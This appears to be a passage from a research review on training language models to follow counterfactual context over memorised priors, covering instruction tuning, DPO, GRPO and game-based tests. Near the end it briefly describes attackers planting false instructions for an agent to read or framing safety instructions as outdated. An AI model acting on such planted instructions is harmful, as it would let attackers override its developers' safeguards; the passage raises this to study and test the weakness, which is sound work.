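In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, the standard step in which a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and good responses. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public datasets. Every 50 steps, they tested whether the models followed text that contradicted their stored knowledge. In one test passage, Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake.

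On passages like this, Llama 2 followed the text 40 percent of the time before it was tuned on one dataset. The figure rose to almost 90 percent early in the tuning, then gradually fell. When the model had to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy", its score also rose, from 40 to 70 percent, and then declined. Meanwhile, its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent it.

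The researchers tested several explanations for the decline. It remained when they removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorising facts that the tests contradicted. It also remained when they kept only the examples that came with a context, but it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context.

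They trace the decline to training examples in which the context matches what the model already remembers. Suppose one passage describes Emmy, an unknown person who loves the violin, and another describes Einstein, who also loved it. The model can learn about Emmy only from the passage, but it may already know about Einstein. Early in training, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so they influence it most, and it learns to use the passage. Once it does well on them, most of the remaining loss comes from examples like Einstein's, and the model can reduce that loss by relying on memory.

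Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They measure reliance on the context as

*M = P(context's answer) / [P(context's answer) + P(stored answer)]*

With a suitable learning rate, *M* rises on the first training step and falls on the second. The proof shows how a reversal can occur, but large models train for many more steps and can combine the two sources in many more ways.

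The two-parameter example used earlier to explain LCV's training can't produce this decline, because in it a familiar rule strengthens the prior and the influence of the stated rule equally. In the one-layer transformer, context and memory share a fixed amount of attention, so strengthening one weakens the other. If LCV's base model behaves more like the transformer, the familiar half of each pair could move it back towards the prior late in training. The double weight on contrary examples might then help by delaying that return.

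### How far added counterfactuals helped

Goyal and colleagues then added counterfactual questions to the tuning data, replacing one name with another throughout each passage. Adding questions equal to 10 percent of the original dataset made the model follow altered biographies much more often. Adding 1 percent to a different dataset produced minimal improvement. Neither addition helped with altered sayings, so training on changed names in passages didn't teach the models to follow contrary instructions in general. All versions used the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the comparison tests the effect of the added data.

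The larger addition also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with factually accurate passages, from 76 to 62 percent. A model that had learned to follow the passage should have done well on SQuAD, because every answer appears in its passage word for word. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual data discouraged answers that agree with the facts. The two-parameter example shows how this could happen. When the rule had no influence and contrary examples counted double, the model came to favour passable walls even under WALL IS STOP. LCV shows no sign of this problem, since its paired version did slightly better than the ordinary one on familiar levels.

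Tuning only the weights that direct attention helped on some altered facts but not on biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning can make models less able to use information from their context. Few examples in the three tuning datasets they examined depend on context. They added an indicator to the examples that do, and models tuned on the marked data did better on tasks that require using the context. Like the special token in the small-transformer experiment, the indicator lets a model learn one behaviour for text it should use and another for everything else.

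### Two early methods for question answering

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat et al., 2022) introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), which aims to make a model follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts the model's memory, and rely on memory when the passage is irrelevant. Some training passages had a false answer swapped in, and the model was trained to give that answer. Others were irrelevant, and the model was trained to give whatever answer the pretrained model gave without any passage.

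KAFT worked well on models of that period. With KAFT, the largest model, PaLM 540B, scored 24 times as high at following altered passages as it did with standard fine-tuning, and six times as high at not taking answers from irrelevant passages. Li and colleagues attribute most of the first gain to the counterfactual examples.

But they also made large gains without any counterfactual examples. In ordinary datasets, the passage often doesn't support the answer, and training on such examples teaches a model to ignore the passage. The table shows how often two models followed altered passages after ordinary fine-tuning on progressively cleaner data.

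| Training data, with no counterfactual examples | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer required even when the passage doesn't support it | 15% | 37% |
| Simple filter for irrelevant passages | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filter | 33% | 54% |
| Stricter filter, without the noisiest dataset | 52% | 69% |

This suggests that any gain from counterfactual data could instead come from a larger share of examples in which the model has to read the context. To show that contradiction itself matters, a study would need a control with the same number of clean examples about facts the model doesn't know, like the passage about Emmy.

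Li and colleagues also checked whether their models had learned the false answers by asking the training questions again without passages. PaLM 540B gave the false answer 0.7 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent before training, and T5 XL's rate rose from 6.1 to 7.2 percent. The models therefore learned few of the false answers. This check doesn't show whether they forgot any true answers.

The other study, *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), uses training examples that are closer to LCV's pairs. Many of its training questions appear twice, once with a true passage and once with a copy in which a different answer replaces the original. For example, a passage about the country that borders both Belarus and Romania names Ukraine in one version and Brazil in the other. The test set has 1,365 true passages and an altered copy of each, so accuracy on the true passages serves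 the same purpose as accuracy on BabaBench's familiar levels.

| Training data for T5 11B | True passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| True passages only | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| With altered passages | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| With empty and unrelated passages | 80.8% | 69.3% |
| With all of these | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Adding altered passages to the training data raised accuracy by 12.8 points where the passage contradicted the facts and by 1.4 points where it didn't. The difference of 11.4 points is almost the same as the 11.1 points in LCV's comparison. If the four scores are treated as independent, DisentQA's difference is about five times its standard error, while LCV's was no larger than its standard error. DisentQA therefore provides much stronger evidence that training on contrary examples helps most where there is a prior to override.

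The experiment doesn't show that pairing true and altered passages on the same question helps, because the control had only true passages and fewer examples in total. No version had true and altered passages on different questions. Both versions used ordinary fine-tuning, which was enough to produce the gain.

The altered passages may also be easy in a way that game boards aren't. After training on all the data, the model did better on altered passages than on true ones. A sentence saying that Brazil borders Belarus is obviously odd, and a model could learn that the odd name is usually the answer. This shortcut would also work on the test passages, because the same replacement procedure produced both the training and test passages.

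Counterfactual examples also helped DisentQA's model recognise when a passage was irrelevant to the question. It correctly labelled 99 percent of such questions unanswerable when trained with counterfactual examples, and 28 percent when trained without them. The small transformer in the Paris experiment never learned to ignore irrelevant premises, but its task was harder because it had to recall stored facts and combine them, while DisentQA's model only had to report that the passage contained no answer.

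Neeman and colleagues also trained a version of their model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. After training on all the example types, its two answers matched on only 18 percent of altered passages. So a model can learn to follow its context and still give a different answer from memory, much as the two-parameter model could follow WALL IS PASS with its prior intact.

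### Penalising the stubborn answer

The Context-DPO results look odd beside the gains from ordinary fine-tuning in these studies. In Context-DPO, ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, while DPO, which also penalises answers from memory, helped a great deal. Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning fails to generalise.

On questions with one altered fact, the rate of answers from memory also changed by no more than about 2 points in any of the four models, which supports the simpler explanation that this training was too weak. This weakens the only comparison described here between a contrastive loss and ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred answers.

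DPO itself made Qwen2 7B much more likely to follow altered passages. In a harder set of questions, every fact needed for the answer has changed. For example, one passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and names a different president of the United States, and the model has to name Moore's head of state. Qwen2 7B followed such passages 10.0 percent of the time before training and 54.9 percent after DPO. On altered passages from Natural Questions, a separate dataset, its score rose from 54.8 to 92.5 percent.

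Rewording the prompt also raised Qwen2's score without any training. When the researchers presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion, its score on the single-fact questions rose from 24.0 to 58.0 percent, about two thirds of the gain from DPO. The original question leaves it unclear whether the user is asking about the passage or the world, so some apparent reversion may be a reasonable reading of the request. With the same rewording, however, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 35.8 to 32.7 percent.

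Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models choose true statements over common misconceptions. Scores changed by at most about 2 points, so the models still preferred true answers when no passage contradicted them. But because TruthfulQA questions come without passages, the test can't measure whether the models had become too willing to accept false passages, the behavior their training rewarded.

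Later work uses this data and questions its goal. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds Bi and colleagues' altered passages to the training of a system that answers from retrieved documents. It follows Goyal and colleagues in arguing that examples a model can answer from memory strengthen its reliance on memory, so the training needs examples where memory is wrong. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a newer aim, situated faithfulness, under which a model should trust its context only when that context is trustworthy.

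That study also shows how hard it is to measure such reliance. Its prompts to use the context and not to use it produced answers in different formats, and the scoring method handled some formats better than others. The difference in scores therefore couldn't isolate the effect of the context. Fine-tuning often changes the format of answers too, so comparisons of scores before and after training can have the same problem.

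### Outdated turns in a conversation

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) studies failures such as a model recommending a curry to a user who now has a stomach ache but said ten turns earlier that they loved spicy food. Despite the similar name, this problem is closer to perseveration than to prior-reversion, because the model is following an earlier part of the conversation.

Liao's method, DZ-TiDPO, changes both the training loss and the model's attention. The training pairs contrast a response that fits the current state of the conversation with one that fits an earlier state. The loss for each pair is

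*L = −w log σ(bD)*

Here *D* is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The weights *w* and *b* depend on how many turns the example lies before the latest one, *k*:

*w = exp(−k/τ)* and *b = β[α + (1 − α) exp(−k/τ)]*

Recent turns therefore count more, and the model can depart further from its original behaviour on older ones. The constant α keeps *b* from falling to zero, and τ sets how quickly older turns lose importance. In the adaptive version, τ shrinks when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, because people often correct themselves in similar words.

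The change to attention directly lowers the scores of older messages. In the fixed version, a message from eight turns ago gets about 61 percent of the attention weight it would otherwise have relative to a current message. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, is exempt.

The table shows how often another language model preferred each version's responses to those of the original Phi-3.5 model. A score of 50 percent means no preference. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the original model scored 21.7.

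| Version | Preferred to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 44.6% | 52.5 |
| LongPO, a method for long contexts | 57.8% | 84.3 |
| New loss only | 48.0% | 31.7 |
| Attention change only | 47.7% | 21.8 |
| Both, fixed τ | 54.9% | 25.4 |
| Both, adaptive τ | 59.0% | 25.4 |

The full method did best and kept perplexity close to the original. The other baselines were two more preference losses and a prompt telling the model to prioritise the latest instruction. The main comparisons didn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

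The results also don't show that the new loss was responsible. When an example comes from the latest turn, *k* is 0, both exponentials equal 1, and the loss is the same as ordinary DPO. Liao notes that the main experiments focus on this case. The main results therefore lack an essential control, which is ordinary DPO with the attention change. A judge may also prefer a response for reasons unrelated to outdated information. On a separate test that measures inertia directly, Liao reports a 7.6 percent reduction compared with DPO.

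Giving priority to recent messages can cause new errors. If a user says they like fruit and later mentions liking Gala apples, they have only added a detail, but the adaptive version may treat the similar wording as a correction and discount the earlier message. An agent playing Baba Is You would have the same difficulty if it kept a full history. When ROCK IS PUSH appears after WALL IS PASS, the agent should keep both rules unless the blocks that formed WALL IS PASS have moved.

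### Shortcuts that the edits don't touch

Kaushik and colleagues (2020) asked people to edit texts such as film reviews just enough to reverse the correct label, then trained smaller text classifiers on the originals and the edits together. These classifiers relied less on words that merely happened to accompany one label. But Huang and colleagues (2020) found that, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on edited examples worked no better on new kinds of data than training on a similar number of unedited ones.

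One explanation, from Joshi and He (2022), is that a classifier learns from an edit that the changed words matter but gets no such signal about useful words left unchanged. It may therefore neglect those words, and misleading patterns elsewhere in the text can persist or even grow stronger. Varying the edits matters more than making many similar ones.

Goyal and colleagues' result with famous sayings fits this explanation, since swapping names in passages taught the models little about the endings of sayings. The explanation also implies that, for LCV, the range of rules in the pairs may matter more than the number of maps. Pairs that change whether walls block Baba do not teach the model that pressing UP might not move Baba up. If a new game reversed the controls, the model could revert to that prior however well it had learned about walls.

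### Why the game is an easier case

LCV's prompt lists every active rule, and all of them are true. Copying the list into the program is always correct, so the task never requires judging whether a premise is relevant or trustworthy. It still requires stored knowledge, such as how to write Python and what PUSH means, but the rules don't contradict that knowledge. The question about Paris is harder because answering it requires working out which stored facts still hold under the premise.

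The game also has clear answers, because a researcher can run a generated program and compare the board it predicts with the real one. Counterfactual questions about the world often can't be checked this way. If Paris had been in Italy, for example, the Eiffel Tower might be in Italy too, or Gustave Eiffel might have built it somewhere else.

Because of these differences, the poor results with GPT-4o aren't strong evidence against LCV. For the same reason, success in the game wouldn't show that a model can override one fact and keep the others in a less orderly setting, such as a company's files, which mix current, outdated and wrong documents.

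Training that always rewards following the stated rule may even make a model worse in that setting, because the model never learns when to ignore a rule. An attacker could exploit this by planting false instructions where an agent will read them. Liao describes a version of this risk in which an attacker presents a model's safety instructions as outdated. Partly for this reason, Liao exempts the system prompt from the attention change.

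Xu and colleagues could test LCV for the same weakness within the game. They could place WALL, IS and PASS near each other but out of line, so that they form no rule, while WALL IS STOP remains active. They could also add a note to the prompt that walls were passable in the previous level. A model that had learned to act on any mention of WALL IS PASS would write a program that lets Baba walk through walls. If LCV made this mistake, adding such decoys to the training boards could help, as irrelevant passages did in KAFT and DisentQA.

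## Reinforcement learning when the strength of the prior is known

Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples shows a model the right answer, while reinforcement learning lets the model act and rewards it when it succeeds, so nobody has to write the answer down. Reinforcement learning could make an agent rely more on its prior, because the familiar action gets most of the rewards, or it could teach the agent when to abandon the prior.

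Ordinary language models make it hard to tell which, because nobody knows how strong their priors are or how much evidence should overturn them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games they had generated themselves.

### A key that sometimes fails

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest might have a key and a hammer beside it. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does.

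Every failure produces the same word, "nothing", so a failed key could mean bad luck or a changed rule. Because the key never worked earlier in the game, an agent that keeps trying it is following what it learned in pretraining rather than perseverating.

### How many failures justify a switch?

Let ν be the share of chests that follow the changed rule, and *k* the number of times the key has failed. A changed chest always produces *k* failures in a row, while a normal one does so with probability 0.2ᵏ. The probability that the rule has changed is the share of changed chests among all those that would have produced the same failures:

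*π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)*

The calculation is easier with odds. If 5 percent of chests have changed, the odds that a given chest has changed start at 1 to 19. A changed chest is five times as likely as a normal one to produce a failure, so each failure multiplies the odds by five. They rise to 5 to 19 (21 percent) after one failure, 25 to 19 (57 percent) after two, and 125 to 19 (87 percent) after three.

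If the agent has only one attempt left, the key will work with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. After one failure, the key has a 63 percent chance of opening the chest and the hammer has a 21 percent chance. After two failures, the chances are 35 percent for the key and 57 percent for the hammer. The best agent therefore tries the key twice before it picks up the hammer.

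The right number of failures depends on how often rules change. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the rule has changed. The last column is an added example.

| Failures of the key | 30% of chests changed | 5% changed | 1% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 68 | 21 | 5 |
| 2 | 91 | 57 | 20 |
| 3 | 98 | 87 | 56 |

An agent that tries the key again after one failure can therefore be acting correctly, and a test that counted every repeated attempt as reversion would penalise the better choice. This matters mainly when the change is hidden and the feedback is unreliable. In card sorting the feedback is always accurate, so one wrong match is enough to rule out the old rule. A rule stated in the prompt, such as WALL IS PASS, leaves no doubt. In Ye's test with silently failing tools, the agent couldn't know whether a failure was temporary, so it was reasonable to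 retry once or twice, but not for 50 turns.

The 0.44 threshold also assumes that a wrong guess is equally bad with either tool. An agent should step on lava only if the probability that it has become safe is far above 0.44.

### Models that copied the hedging

A scripted player produced the training games. It tried the usual tool first and, after each failure, switched with probability π(k). After two failures, it picked up the hammer only 57 percent of the time, although the hammer was always the better choice by then.

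The main models had 10.7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured the probability of switching as

*s(k) = P(other tool) / [P(other tool) + P(usual tool)]*

Unlike the adaptation score, this ratio ignores whatever probability the model gives to other actions.

Before any reinforcement learning, the models hedged almost exactly as the player did. For a rule that changes 5 percent of the time, they gave the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two. They switched sooner for rules that changed more often, so they had learned how reliable each rule was.

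### Learning from groups of attempts

The researchers then trained the models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes *N* attempts at the same problem. Here an attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the agent leaves the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

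*Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N) / N*

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The key never opens a changed chest, so the model can learn from a group of attempts to switch only if at least one of them uses the hammer and succeeds.

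The next table shows how 200 training steps of 512 attempts each changed the probability of switching, in percent.

| Rule | Failures so far | Before | After | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 5% of the time | 1 | 22 | 10 | usual tool |
| Changes 5% of the time | 2 | 56 | 77 | other tool |
| Changes 30% of the time | 1 | 67 | 84 | other tool |

The models moved towards the better bet in both directions, so the training didn't simply make them more or less likely to switch. On new problems, the training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player.

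However, the models' probabilities became less accurate as estimates of whether the rule had changed. After one failure, the chance that the rule has changed is 21 percent, but the trained model switches 10 percent of the time. GRPO rewards good choices, so a model that always chooses the better option gets no extra reward for expressing uncertainty.

### When the model hardly ever tries the hammer

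In these first experiments, the models already switched fairly often before reinforcement learning began. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made early switching rare in the pretraining games by replacing most of them with games by a second player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. The switch then appeared in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions that followed two failures.

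They ran GRPO 210 times across seven levels of how often the model needed to switch from the key to the hammer. At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. When the switch was needed in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it. Those runs strengthened the prior, cutting the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key still earned rewards on normal chests, and the model was hardly ever rewarded for using the hammer.

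Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some of them. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. That habit is enough here because each obstacle has only two tools. Ye's test has three groups of tools, so an agent that gives up on one group still has to find out which of the others works.

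### Counting the groups that succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would learn from the original model alone. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that a single attempt at problem *i* switches in time and wins. The expected number of successful groups is

*D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]*

with one term for each group in the run. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run even odds of learning to switch. With 10, the odds were about one in ten, and with 80, about nine in ten.

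This explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. With 256 attempts per group, a run covers only 400 problems. About 20 of those have a changed rule, and only about half of the 20 allow enough moves to win after two failures. So the model could learn the switch from at most about 10 groups, however many attempts within them found the hammer. It learned the switch in only 1 of 10 such runs, compared with 9 of 10 when the groups had four attempts. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, it learned the switch in all 10 runs.

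Runs at 1 in 232 also failed because they had too few successes. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula implies that a run would need about 40 times the original amount of training to have an even chance of learning it.

The figure of 35 applies only to this world and training recipe. With a lower learning rate, for instance, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and all the games used the same simple templates. An ordinary language model gets its priors from far more varied text and usually has more than two actions to choose from.

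The researchers ran a preliminary test on a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, whose priors come from ordinary pretraining. After one failure, its final version switched 95 percent of the time when its prior was weak and 74 percent when it was strong. By the formula above, switching that early is right only if more than about 14 percent of the rules have changed, so this model may abandon its priors too soon. It won only 60 percent of games in the normal world, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they couldn't train it with GRPO.

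### Showing the rare action instead of waiting for it

Supervised counterfactual examples should avoid the problem of rare successes, because they contain the right action even if the model would never choose it. Suppose a model facing a changed chest chooses the hammer with probability *p*. One supervised example that uses the hammer pushes up its log-odds by 1 − *p*. One attempt in reinforcement learning pushes them up by about *p*(1 − *p*) on average, because the model must choose the hammer to earn a reward. If *p* is 1/232, the supervised push is about 232 times as large.

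This is an inference from how the two methods work. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't compare GRPO with supervised counterfactual examples, so the size of the practical advantage is unknown.

The experiment also shows a drawback of imitation. The original models learned, as in ordinary fine-tuning, by predicting the next word of the scripted player's games, and they copied the player's hedging. Supervised examples would need to show the better bet each time, including cases where the agent should try the key again, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check whether the agent succeeded.

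Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing the two in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma2 models a set of buttons with different average payoffs and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. With 10 buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40 percent of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 percent. The models settled on the best button they had found and stopped trying new ones.

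The largest model often failed to act on its own reasoning. When told to calculate which button a standard exploration algorithm would press, it got the answer right 87 percent of the time. When its answer was right, it pressed the button it had calculated in only 21 percent of cases and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58 percent.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50 to 70 percent. Fine-tuning on games played by the exploration algorithm worked better and brought the model close to the algorithm's performance. This fits the inference about rare actions, but the models had no strong prior about the buttons to override.

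Like demonstrations, tips that an agent writes for itself can supply missing successes. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated science lab that had to turn on a red light bulb in another room. Under GRPO, the agent kept trying to examine the bulb without going to that room, and its score stopped improving. When the researchers let the agent write tips after each game and use them in later training, it scored 128.6 percent higher across the lab's tasks than with GRPO.

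### The two methods under changed rules

In 2025, reinforcement learning seemed clearly better than supervised fine-tuning at preparing models for changed rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate streets using compass directions, then tested it with left and right instead. Its accuracy per step on that test was 80.8 percent before the training, 91.8 percent after reinforcement learning and 1.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

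Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this difference to the training data. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with instructions that always called the moves up, down, left and right. They then tested the models with prompts that gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up. In a second test, the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the new names. The table shows success rates in percent for a Qwen model.

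| Training | Usual names | Numbers as names | Random symbols as names | New names in the prompt, only old ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Supervised, varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Supervised, varied names and worked reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The last column measures reversion directly. The model trained on fixed names could still play, but it kept giving the old names after the prompt had replaced them. Varying the names in training corrected this without any change to the loss.

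Only the supervised models in the middle rows saw varied names, so the table doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method. Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised training here. The original models hardly ever earned a reward, so Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned them briefly on worked examples.

Later results also depend on the data and the task. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems carried over to other kinds of reasoning just as well as reinforcement learning did, once both used the same number of attempts. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that only reinforcement learning carried over to new kinds of code, but its problems required models to infer a hidden value rather than override a prior.

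*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training with GRPO on tools whose rules changed after training. For example, a tool that had halved a price now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new rule. The supervised model tended to go back to the old number, while the GRPO model followed the new rule more often. Both models did badly when the description reversed the order in which they had to use two tools.

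The researchers then altered 30 percent of the supervised examples by adding unexpected errors, impossible tasks and reworded tool descriptions. This cut the accuracy loss on the reversed-order test from 28.0 to 9.8 points. Rewording the names and descriptions alone cut it to 10.6 points, though it left the tools' rules unchanged. Some of the benefit of counterfactual training might therefore come from any variation that makes a model read the rules. But these models, like those in the Sokoban experiment, had learned the old rules during fine-tuning, and an expectation from pretraining may be harder to override.

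In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied assumptions that agents bring to a task, such as being able to write files to a particular directory. They changed the computer so that one such assumption no longer held, without telling the agent, and checked that the task was still possible. They then trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on three sets of 8,000 tasks. The table shows the percentage of separate test tasks the model solved.

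| Training tasks | Unchanged tests | Changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| All unchanged | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Half unchanged, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| Half unchanged, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 |

Training only on unchanged tasks widened the gap between the two tests from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The model was proportionally no more rigid than before, though, because it still solved about a fifth as many changed tasks as unchanged ones. Adding changed tasks to the training raised that ratio to about half. The original model already solved some changed tasks, so GRPO had successes to reinforce.

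The last two rows separate the effect of including changed tasks from the effect of pairing them with their originals, which Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't do. Including changed tasks added 16.5 points on the changed tests, more than three times the standard error with 140 test tasks. Pairing added only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.
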